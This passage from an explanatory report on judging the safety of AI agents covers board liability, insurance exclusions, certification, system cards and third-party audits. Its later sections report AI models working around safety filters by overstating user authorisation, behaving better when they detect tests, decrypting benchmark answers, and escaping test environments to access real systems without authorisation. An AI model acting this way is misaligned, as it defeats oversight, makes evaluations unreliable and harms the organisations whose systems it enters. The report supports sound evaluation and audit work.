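They can also check how complete the supplier's incident notices were. Suppose the supplier reported six serious errors, the retailer found nine by itself, and three were on both lists. The retailer had found half of the supplier's six. If it also found about half of all the errors, there were about 18:

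6 × 9 ÷ 3 = 18

The two lists together contain 12 different errors, so about six more may have gone unnoticed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of those they catch again. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it is too low if both sides tend to notice the same obvious errors. The retailer still learns more about the agent from it than from receiving last year's SOC 2 report again.

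The retailer has the most bargaining power just before it renews the contract, provided that it can still do without the agent. If it has closed its call centre by then, the supplier knows that the retailer depends on the agent. The retailer should therefore set the renewal tests in the first contract, with a maximum number of dangerous answers and a right to leave if the agent exceeds it.

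## Boards and insurers

The retailer's directors won't read 400,000 conversations about heaters and refunds, but if a shopper dies, shareholders may ask a court to decide whether the directors tried to find out how safe the agent was. The retailer's insurer may have to pay a claim over the death, so it also has a reason to look at the same records.

### Why missing minutes matter in Delaware

Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware courts decide what their directors owe shareholders. Under the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors can be personally liable for overseeing the company in bad faith, but not for poor judgement alone. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* explains that directors must make a good-faith effort to give the company a proper reporting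 system and must not knowingly ignore the system's warnings.

In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries in Texas caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, reviewed the company's books and records and then sued its directors. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), he alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no process for receiving food safety reports. The law firm Troutman adds that managers gave the board only favourable information while the problems grew.

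The lower court dismissed the suit because it thought Marchand was complaining about how well Blue Bell's monitoring worked, when he needed to show that there wasn't any. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in June 2019. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) wrote that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food regulations did not imply that the board itself was monitoring safety. The ruling let the suit continue and did not decide whether the directors were liable.

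Missing entries in a record are usually hard to detect. Board minutes are an exception because boards meet on known dates and an outsider can tell what they should have discussed. Blue Bell had repeated positive tests for listeria. According to the legal database Midpage's summary of the ruling, the fact that the minutes recorded no discussion of these tests helped to support the inference that the board had made no effort.

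In a more recent case, though, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed shareholders' claims against Boeing's directors on 13 August 2026. The claims followed an accident in January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of a Boeing jet in mid-air. Boeing's board had created a safety committee after the fatal 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that bad faith remains hard to plead even after a widely reported event.

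Directors therefore have a strong legal reason to set up a committee, receive regular reports and keep minutes, but a much weaker one to find out whether the reports are right. Detailed reports can also increase their legal risk. If the minutes show that the retailer's board heard about 12 dangerous answers on recalled products and did nothing, a shareholder can argue that the directors ignored a warning. Managers who know this may be tempted to send the board vaguer reports.

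*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI by May 2026. The first claim may depend on how central AI is to the company. The Denver firm sells only its agent, so its position resembles Blue Bell's. The retailer sells thousands of products, and a court might regard product safety, but not a chatbot, as central to its business. Bongiorno and colleagues also note that AI systems often work as black boxes, which makes them harder to monitor. That could excuse a board that received an incomplete explanation, but it is unlikely to excuse a board that never asked for one.

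### What companies tell investors

Most S&P 500 companies now list AI as a risk in their annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The share rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 and 72% in 2025, according to counts by the Conference Board, a business research group, and the data firm ESGAUGE (Vien, 2025, *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*). The 72% figure was based on filings up to mid-August, and the Conference Board's next report put the 2025 share at 83% (PR Newswire, 2026, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*).

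Few US companies say that their board oversees AI. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, reviewed the public disclosures of 3,048 US companies and found that 245 of them, or 8%, disclosed board oversight of AI. Larger companies seem much more likely to do so. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) found that just over half of the S&P 100 disclosed board oversight, though fewer than a third disclosed both oversight and a formal AI policy.

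These counts cover only what companies publish. A board may discuss AI often without telling investors, or mention it to them after only a brief presentation. Adding a sentence about AI risk also takes little effort and helps protect a company against accusations that it hid something. Expertise is harder to add, and the Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. Most boards would therefore struggle to spot a test that left out recalls.

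### Insurers exclude generative AI

A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Older policies mostly didn't mention AI, so it was unclear whether a claim involving a chatbot would be covered like any other. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now removing this ambiguity, more often by excluding AI than by explicitly covering it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, is for the commercial general liability policy. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a trade association for insurance agents, gives the definition of generative AI, which covers any system trained on data "with the ability to create content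 or responses". The retailer's agent clearly fits. If the agent tells a shopper that a recalled heater is safe and the house burns down, an insurer with this exclusion can refuse to pay. A model that only produces a credit score is a less clear case, because it is debatable whether a number is a response.

Other policies may still pay for some AI losses. Jones Day (2026) suggests that directors' and officers' insurance could cover claims that a company exaggerated its AI, and that cyber or property insurance could cover lost business after an AI failure. None of these policies would obviously cover the retailer for a fire in a customer's home.

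It isn't yet clear which insurers have put the exclusions into customers' policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing them with regulators, but that their use might remain unknown until policies came up for renewal. An expert it quoted expected rapid adoption in most types of insurance. Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option to use it, and the insurer may do so for only some customers.

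The exclusion applies however careful a company is, because it lists no tests that an applicant can pass to get the cover back. The retailer has to either persuade its insurer to leave the form out or buy separate cover. In both cases, it would be sensible to bring the documents and test results it got from the Denver firm, a record of past incidents, and the contract that specifies which losses the supplier pays for. The underwriter decides how much of this to ask for and whether it changes the price.

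### AIUC-1, a standard with a policy attached

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that raised $15 million in 2025, is more specific about what an applicant must show. It wrote a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for agents that meet it. The standard has 50 requirements and is modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's credit ratings, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's founder Rune Kvist.

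According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an applicant first decides which agent the certificate will cover. Testers then attack the agent, trying to make it leak data, produce harmful output or use its tools unsafely, and an auditor checks the company's evidence against the standard. The standard calls for outside tests at least every three months, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate relies on yearly visits. Established certifiers have joined in, including BSI, whose *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also combines attacks with an audit.

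In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company to get an insurance policy through AIUC-1 certification. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and that the policy covers what ElevenLabs' voice agents do when customers deploy them. Insured losses include leaked data and money lost because an agent made something up. Established insurers back the policy.

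Five thousand attacks are many more than most buyers could run, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. The testers choose attacks they expect to be difficult, while most shoppers ask simple questions, such as when the store closes. If the attacks are spread evenly over 50 kinds of failure, there are only 100 of each. With no failures in 100 attempts, the testers can rule out a failure rate above about 3% for that kind of attack. A policy for financial loss and leaked data also might not pay for a fatal fire, and the new exclusion may already have removed that cover from the retailer's general policy.

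A more basic objection, from the security specialist Zeltser, is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. The supplier chooses its own auditor, as with SOC 2, and has some say in which tools and data flows the certificate covers. The Denver firm might, for instance, try to certify its agent without the refund tool. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and got much of the blame for inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

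AIUC's founders reject the comparison with rating agencies. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, they say AIUC has "skin in the game" because claims from insured agents reduce its commission. Rating agencies differ in this respect, but AIUC's commission is only a share of the premium. If AIUC certifies a bad agent and a customer loses $2 million, the insurers behind the policy pay the claim, and AIUC loses some future income. Those insurers have the strongest reason to check the tests. They could choose and pay the testers themselves, which would be close to the arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

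### How regulators examine the insurers

Insurers also use AI themselves, to set prices, assess applicants and handle claims. In the US, the states supervise them, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has drafted a common set of questions. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*, since renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, has four parts, or exhibits:

- A: how much the insurer uses AI
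- B: how it governs its systems
- C: details of its high-risk models
- D: the data that go into them

Twelve states began trying out the questions in March 2026. Some used them in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them out as a separate questionnaire, according to the NAIC's minutes of an August meeting (NAIC, 2026). The commissioners aimed to adopt a final version at their autumn meeting. *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reports that industry groups heavily criticised the project before it began.

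NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists some useful changes that resulted from the trial. Regulators now explicitly ask for an inventory of models. An insurer that answers the governance questions as a checklist also has to cite a document and page number for each answer, which makes a "yes" much easier to check than in most customer questionnaires. Some models may still go unreported, because a regulator may let the insurer set its own threshold for which are important enough to report, as long as it discloses that threshold.

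At the August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, said that to show its controls work, an insurer should be able to point to a case in which a person challenged an AI result, changed it or stopped the process. A monitoring dashboard "that never changes anything is weak evidence", he said. Asked whether insurers were putting their procedures in writing, he replied that he mostly heard about them in conversation and hadn't seen much documentation. Insurers most consistently told him that a human is in the loop. AM Best doesn't collect this information systematically, so his impression may not hold for the whole industry. But it suggests that some insurers would have trouble meeting the demands they might make of an applicant.

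Connecticut, one of the twelve states, has proposed going further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December that insurers there would have to keep testing such systems and have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions.

### Does paying for losses make insurers better readers?

An insurer loses money if it believes a false record, whereas an auditor gets the same fee whether or not the agent is safe. The insurer can also refuse to pay if it finds after a loss that the application contained an important false statement. This gives applicants a reason to be truthful, which customer questionnaires often don't. Kvist argues from history that these incentives work. He told Fortune (2025) that Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in response to house fires, that electrical appliance testing grew out of the insurance industry,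 and that car insurers built the standards for crash tests.

Fires and car crashes are common, though, and insurers had plenty of claims to learn from. Suppose an insurer wants to price a year of cover for the retailer's agent, which has 400,000 conversations. One in 10,000 leads to a wrong refund of $100 on average, and one in 10 million leads to a fatal fire that costs $10 million:

refunds: 400,000 ÷ 10,000 × $100 = $4,000

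fires: 400,000 ÷ 10,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $400,000

Nearly all the expected cost comes from the fires. If the true rate of fatal errors is one in 100 million conversations, the fires cost only $40,000 a year on average, and a fair premium falls by about 90%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 10 million, the insurer would need about 30 million conversations without a fatal error, or 75 years of the retailer's logs. Tests can still show that the agent is bad at recalls, which would be a good reason to charge more or refuse coverage, but the insurer can't use them to determine which of the two premiums is right.

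Shared base models make this worse. Suppose 1,000 insured agents each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If they all run on the same model and fail because of the same flaw, the average is the same, but the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other, which it may not survive.

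Instead of studying every applicant's records, an insurer can attach a two-page exclusion to the policy, which costs almost nothing and removes the whole risk. A cap on payments also reduces the insurer's incentive to study the records, though by less. With a limit of $1 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a fire costs $2 million or $10 million. It also has little reason to look for harm that never becomes a claim, such as when a scoring tool wrongly denies credit to someone who never finds out about the error.

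So insurers have a better reason than most readers to check a record, but only for losses they have agreed to pay. The retailer should ask the Denver firm for its insurance policy as well as its certificate, and check the policy's limit, its exclusions and whether it covers bodily injury. If the insurer saw the agent's test results and still agreed to cover a fatal fire for $10 million, the retailer learns more from that than from the certificate. If the policy covers only wrong refunds, the retailer still has to find out about the heaters itself.

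## AI developers' own safety reports

Like most companies that sell AI products, the Denver firm pays a large developer to use the model that writes its agent's answers. If an insurer asks how easily a shopper can trick the agent into paying a refund, part of the answer has to come from that developer. The main public document is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Some cards run to more than 200 pages, but none covers a use as specific as handling refunds for heaters.

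### The card for Claude Opus 5.5

The firm might build its agent on Claude Opus 5.5, which the developer Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model compares it mostly with earlier Claude models, which helps a firm that already uses one and is considering an upgrade.

The results on misuse are mixed. When testers sent a single harmful request, Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. The surveillance result could matter to a home-goods chain, because a shopper might ask the agent which luggage tracker is hardest to notice in someone else's car.

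Anthropic also tested the model as an agent that writes code and operates a computer. Of the models compared, it helped most often with harmless and ambiguous security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Both results could come from a general tendency to comply. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported test of prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in text the agent reads.

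Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. This is a reasonable way to measure the model itself, but customers can't tell from the results how many malicious requests would also get past the safeguards. The safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic has "temporarily" set its filters against cyberattacks to block more than usual while it works on reducing false alarms. The Denver firm's programmers might find in October that the model won't check their code for security holes and in January that it will, but their audit trail would have the same model name for both months.

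Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, has a good example of how to read figures about errors. On factual questions that the model had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor. It gave more correct answers and also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. With invented numbers for 1,000 questions, the change might look like this:

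| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 600 | 150 | 250 | 450 |
| New model | 640 | 200 | 160 | 440 |

The two scores are almost the same, but the new model gives a third more wrong answers. That makes it a worse choice for a retailer whose agent should tell a shopper to call the store when it doesn't recognise a heater.

According to the same card, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of responses the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. If the retailer's 400,000 conversations contain ten responses each, the same rate would give fewer than 400 cases. The retailer's actual rate could differ, because shoppers' questions are very different from Anthropic's engineering work. Still, the finding is one more reason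 to have the payment system enforce the refund limit.

### The customer's system is a different one

Anthropic tested the model without the instructions, product catalogue and refund tool that the Denver firm adds to the version it sells, and these additions can change the results a lot. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own chat site, claude.ai, improved how the model dealt with harmful requests. A firm that connects its own software to the model writes its own instructions and may not get that improvement.

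Switching to a new model version could also change how the firm's agent behaves, even if the firm's instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, describes how the model's behaviour differs from that of Opus 5, including on tasks it carries out unattended. The firm therefore has to repeat its 400 test conversations after a switch, whatever the card reports.

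Customers of other developers may have less to read. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, has complained about this several times. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he wrote that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described many tests without giving the results, and that Anthropic's 150-page card had a few such gaps. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" by comparison. Customers can't check results that a developer doesn't publish, though the length of a card doesn't measure the model's safety.

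### The European code and California's SB 53

Developers began publishing these reports voluntarily. The EU and California now require some of the contents, and Anthropic has written a single compliance framework to cover both.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, are separate from the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had to write technical documentation and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons.

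The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties. Developers that sign its transparency chapter promise to keep each version of their documentation for ten years and to answer requests from companies that build on their model, normally within 14 days. If the Denver firm sells its agent in Europe, asking the developer is therefore a better way to get information than searching the card. Under the safety chapter, developers send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, explaining why they accept the remaining risk. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk, so customers may never see the full argument.

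The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have another year to comply.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people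 are in imminent danger. They must explain any redactions in the published documents and keep the full text for five years.

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the maximum EU fine, which would be $1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes it riskier for a developer to publish reassurances that its own staff don't believe.

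Neither set of rules was designed for risks such as a shopping agent's bad advice about heaters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This largely explains why so many pages of the cards cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. The firm has to manage the risk of a house fire that follows a shopping agent's bad advice.

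### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how open AI developers are about their models. It covers 100 aspects of how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. A company gets a point for each aspect on which it discloses enough.

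Seven companies submitted reports about their main models for the latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, and the researchers prepared reports for six others, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranks IBM first with 95 points and xAI and Midjourney joint last with 14 each. The best-known developers ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

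The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to about 40. Part of the fall occurred because the researchers added new questions and scored several companies for the first time. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could have lost points. Comparing companies within one year is more informative. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses got about five times as many points as the other nine for information on how they build their models. Business customers ask for this information and can switch suppliers, which probably helps explain the gap. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise openness.

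A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a developer would get the same point for publishing a bad test result as for publishing a good one. The index also goes out of date quickly. The December 2025 edition scored Anthropic on Claude 4, which the company has since replaced several times.

### Models that notice the test

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when a developer calls a model safer than the last one, the developer means that it scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. One problem with such tests is that models can now often tell when they are being tested.

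*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) measured how telling a model that it is being tested affects its results. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that lets a model get a good score without doing the work. The model attempted the task many times, then again with one line added at the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour.

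| | Took the shortcut, ordinary prompt | Took the shortcut, with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly changed the older model's behavior, but with it the newer one took the shortcut about a fifth as often. A customer who saw only the 7% would badly misjudge how the model behaves when the prompt doesn't mention a test. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, using one obvious honeypot, and calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts less often than Fable 5.1 under the ordinary prompt, so some of the improvement seems to be real.

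*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In both, an agent in the middle of a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, so customers cannot assume that every published result is a best case.

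The researchers' explanation is that a model's behaviour depends on what it infers the test is for. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but it did much better when told the test's true purpose and much worse when told a false one. A model that infers the test is about finishing the job may ignore a warning that it would follow in real use. This may also explain Fable 5.2's reaction, since the added line told the model about the test and hinted that behaviour was what counted.

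Anthropic looks for this problem in its own tests. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model then judges whether the tested model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The second model found this in 36% of the transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, according to results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of which way these choices went or how much they changed the results.

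One can get a rough idea of the size with some assumptions. Say that Opus 5.5 would misbehave in 2% of scenarios if it took them all for real, and that it behaves perfectly in the 36% where it notices the test. The audit would then find:

0.64 × 2% ≈ 1.3%

The true rate would be about one and a half times the measured one, and a customer could allow for that by leaving a margin. The gap would be much larger if the model noticed mainly the tempting scenarios, because those are where it would otherwise have misbehaved. In the extreme case, the audit would find no misbehavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of its argument, the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company believes.

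The Denver firm can avoid some of this problem by testing with its real conversations. A transcript of a shopper who asked about a heater last winter gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested than a scenario invented by a researcher does. The firm can also check whether the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does in real use, according to the logs, as OpenAI has started to do.

### Benchmarks wear out

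A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was for a long time the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the test no longer measured much. Many of the automatic checks OpenAI audited were rejecting correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems during training, so a higher score could mean that a model programs better or that it remembers more.

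A model can also find the answers during the test. BrowseComp tests how well models track down obscure information on the web, and some of its answers have leaked into papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also reports cases in which the model recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Anyone who saw only the final score would have credited the model with good research.

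Safety tests also become less informative as models improve, which can be more awkward for the developer. Anthropic tests how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign, using a version of the model without the usual safety training. That version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models seem to have reached the top of the test's scale and the campaign's targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but the use of simulated people was already a limitation before the test, and a warning range isn't worth much if the developer can call the result inconclusive when a model reaches it. It would be more convincing if the developer stated in advance what it would do in that case, even if that were only to run a harder test with real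 people.

### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge whether a model could help people make biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and "CB-2" if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

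Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from the evidence for the November decision. In one exercise, teams used the model on two difficult scientific tasks, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and at computation, but a poor judge of what is new and which technical details matter.

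Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but he doubts the method used to decide this. Each model does a little better than the last, Anthropic judges that its scores are still too low, and nobody outside the company knows what score would be high enough. He expects that some day a model will improve abruptly or someone will find a way around its weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Anthropic's August risk report also lists sudden change as a limitation, in its chapter on models that act against their developer's intentions.

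Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold such as "functionally replacing rare expert talent" takes judgement. JPMorgan's reviewers similarly had a great deal of freedom in interpreting their numbers. The wording of a threshold can also change. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover significant help to attackers in general. Anthropic calls the narrower wording a revision in its policy document, but called it a clarification in the system card. Readers comparing two system cards therefore have to check whether "not crossed" refers to the same threshold in both.

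He disagrees outright with another of the November decisions, on whether AI has greatly accelerated Anthropic's research. The research nonprofit METR had just estimated that the research was going about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. METR's estimate is so close to a doubling, and so uncertain, that the decision depends almost entirely on who makes it.

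### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic ran most of the tests in its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card itself, and outsiders ran some. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access and five tasks, and took no payment. It wrote the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on it. METR looked at whether the model would speed up AI research. It states that it wasn't checking Anthropic's compliance with any threshold or whether the model had particular alignment properties. A customer who reads on the release page that METR tested the model could easily assume that it had checked these things.

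The terms were stricter for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. In return, METR got more access than an ordinary customer would, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails. In most outside testing at present, testers get more access if they accept more control by the developer over what they can publish.

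The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants auditors to have much deeper access. In January 2026 it proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how far an audit can be relied on. At level 1, auditors examine one system for a limited time, much as outside testers do today. At each higher level, they see more confidential information and take less of it on trust. Level 4 requires continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, which would be strong enough for a treaty between rival countries. AVERI, which doesn't plan to do the audits itself, recommends level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

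METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* indicates what auditors would do with such access that they could not do with a model's answers alone. They would analyse the developer's internal incidents, examine whether its training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour, and assess whether the developer's own AI agents could do serious harm undetected.

The events of July 2026 are a good argument for access to stored records in particular. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic could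 find them because it had kept the transcripts. Five weeks later, in the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and cited such incidents as a reason. An outside auditor with the same transcripts could have made the same search without waiting for OpenAI's disclosure.

One objection to deep audits is that they need skilled people, computing power and the developer's staff time, and can't easily keep up with releases. Anthropic published major cards on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. An auditor who needed ten weeks per model and started on 1 September would have finished the first on 10 November, when the third was already out. It makes more sense to audit how the company tests and decides, and to spot-check single models, but customers then have to accept that nobody independent has looked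 closely at the version they are using.

The argument for secrecy is harder to rebut. A full account of how a model fails to refuse weapons questions would also help attackers, and the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are worth stealing. Auditors can work on the developer's premises and publish only their conclusions. That protects the secrets, but readers again have to trust the auditor's sign-off, as they do with a SOC 2 report.

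According to an anonymous commentary, *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator* (claudenews, 2026), Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models but concedes that it would be better if the developer weren't paying. Accenture also uses Claude and helps other companies install it, so a damaging finding could hurt its own business. claudenews defends the arrangement by arguing that only a large firm can supply enough people. A handful of AI developers could quite cheaply set up a central fund like the one that paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Their business customers have good reason to ask for such a fund, because they have no way to test for most of what is in a system card.

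## The Nimrod safety case and the argument from records to safety

A system card reports test results, but customers mostly have to work out for themselves whether those results show that their use of a model is safe enough. A company that writes a safety case has to make that argument itself. The case consists of a claim, the conditions under which it should hold, the evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. For a lift, the claim might be that the cable won't break, on condition that no more than eight people ride at once and an engineer inspects it every six months. The evidence might be a load test and the inspection reports. The argument would be that the cable held ten times the weight of eight people, and that six months of wear can't use up that margin. Without the argument, a reader would have the test results and inspection reports but couldn't tell whether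 they support the claim.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares making a safety case to the work of a defence lawyer, who has to explain to a jury why the exhibits support the client. Unlike a defendant's innocence, however, an aircraft's safety should not be presumed. British law has required safety cases from nuclear operators since 1965 and from offshore oil operators since 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Safety cases for military aircraft followed in 2002. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet had one by 2005, and one of the aircraft caught fire in 2006.

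### Fourteen deaths after the sign-off

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, exploded over Afghanistan soon after taking on fuel in mid-air. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died. The defence secretary appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling and reached a compartment with a pipe carrying very hot air.

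The danger had built up over decades. The manufacturer fitted the pipe in about 1969, extended the system ten years later and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The safety case was the best chance to notice the combined effect of these changes. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, according to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

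BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for more work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. Leaving hazards open was not wrong in itself, and the ministry could have used an honest list of them to see where to look. But Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then rated H73 as "tolerable".

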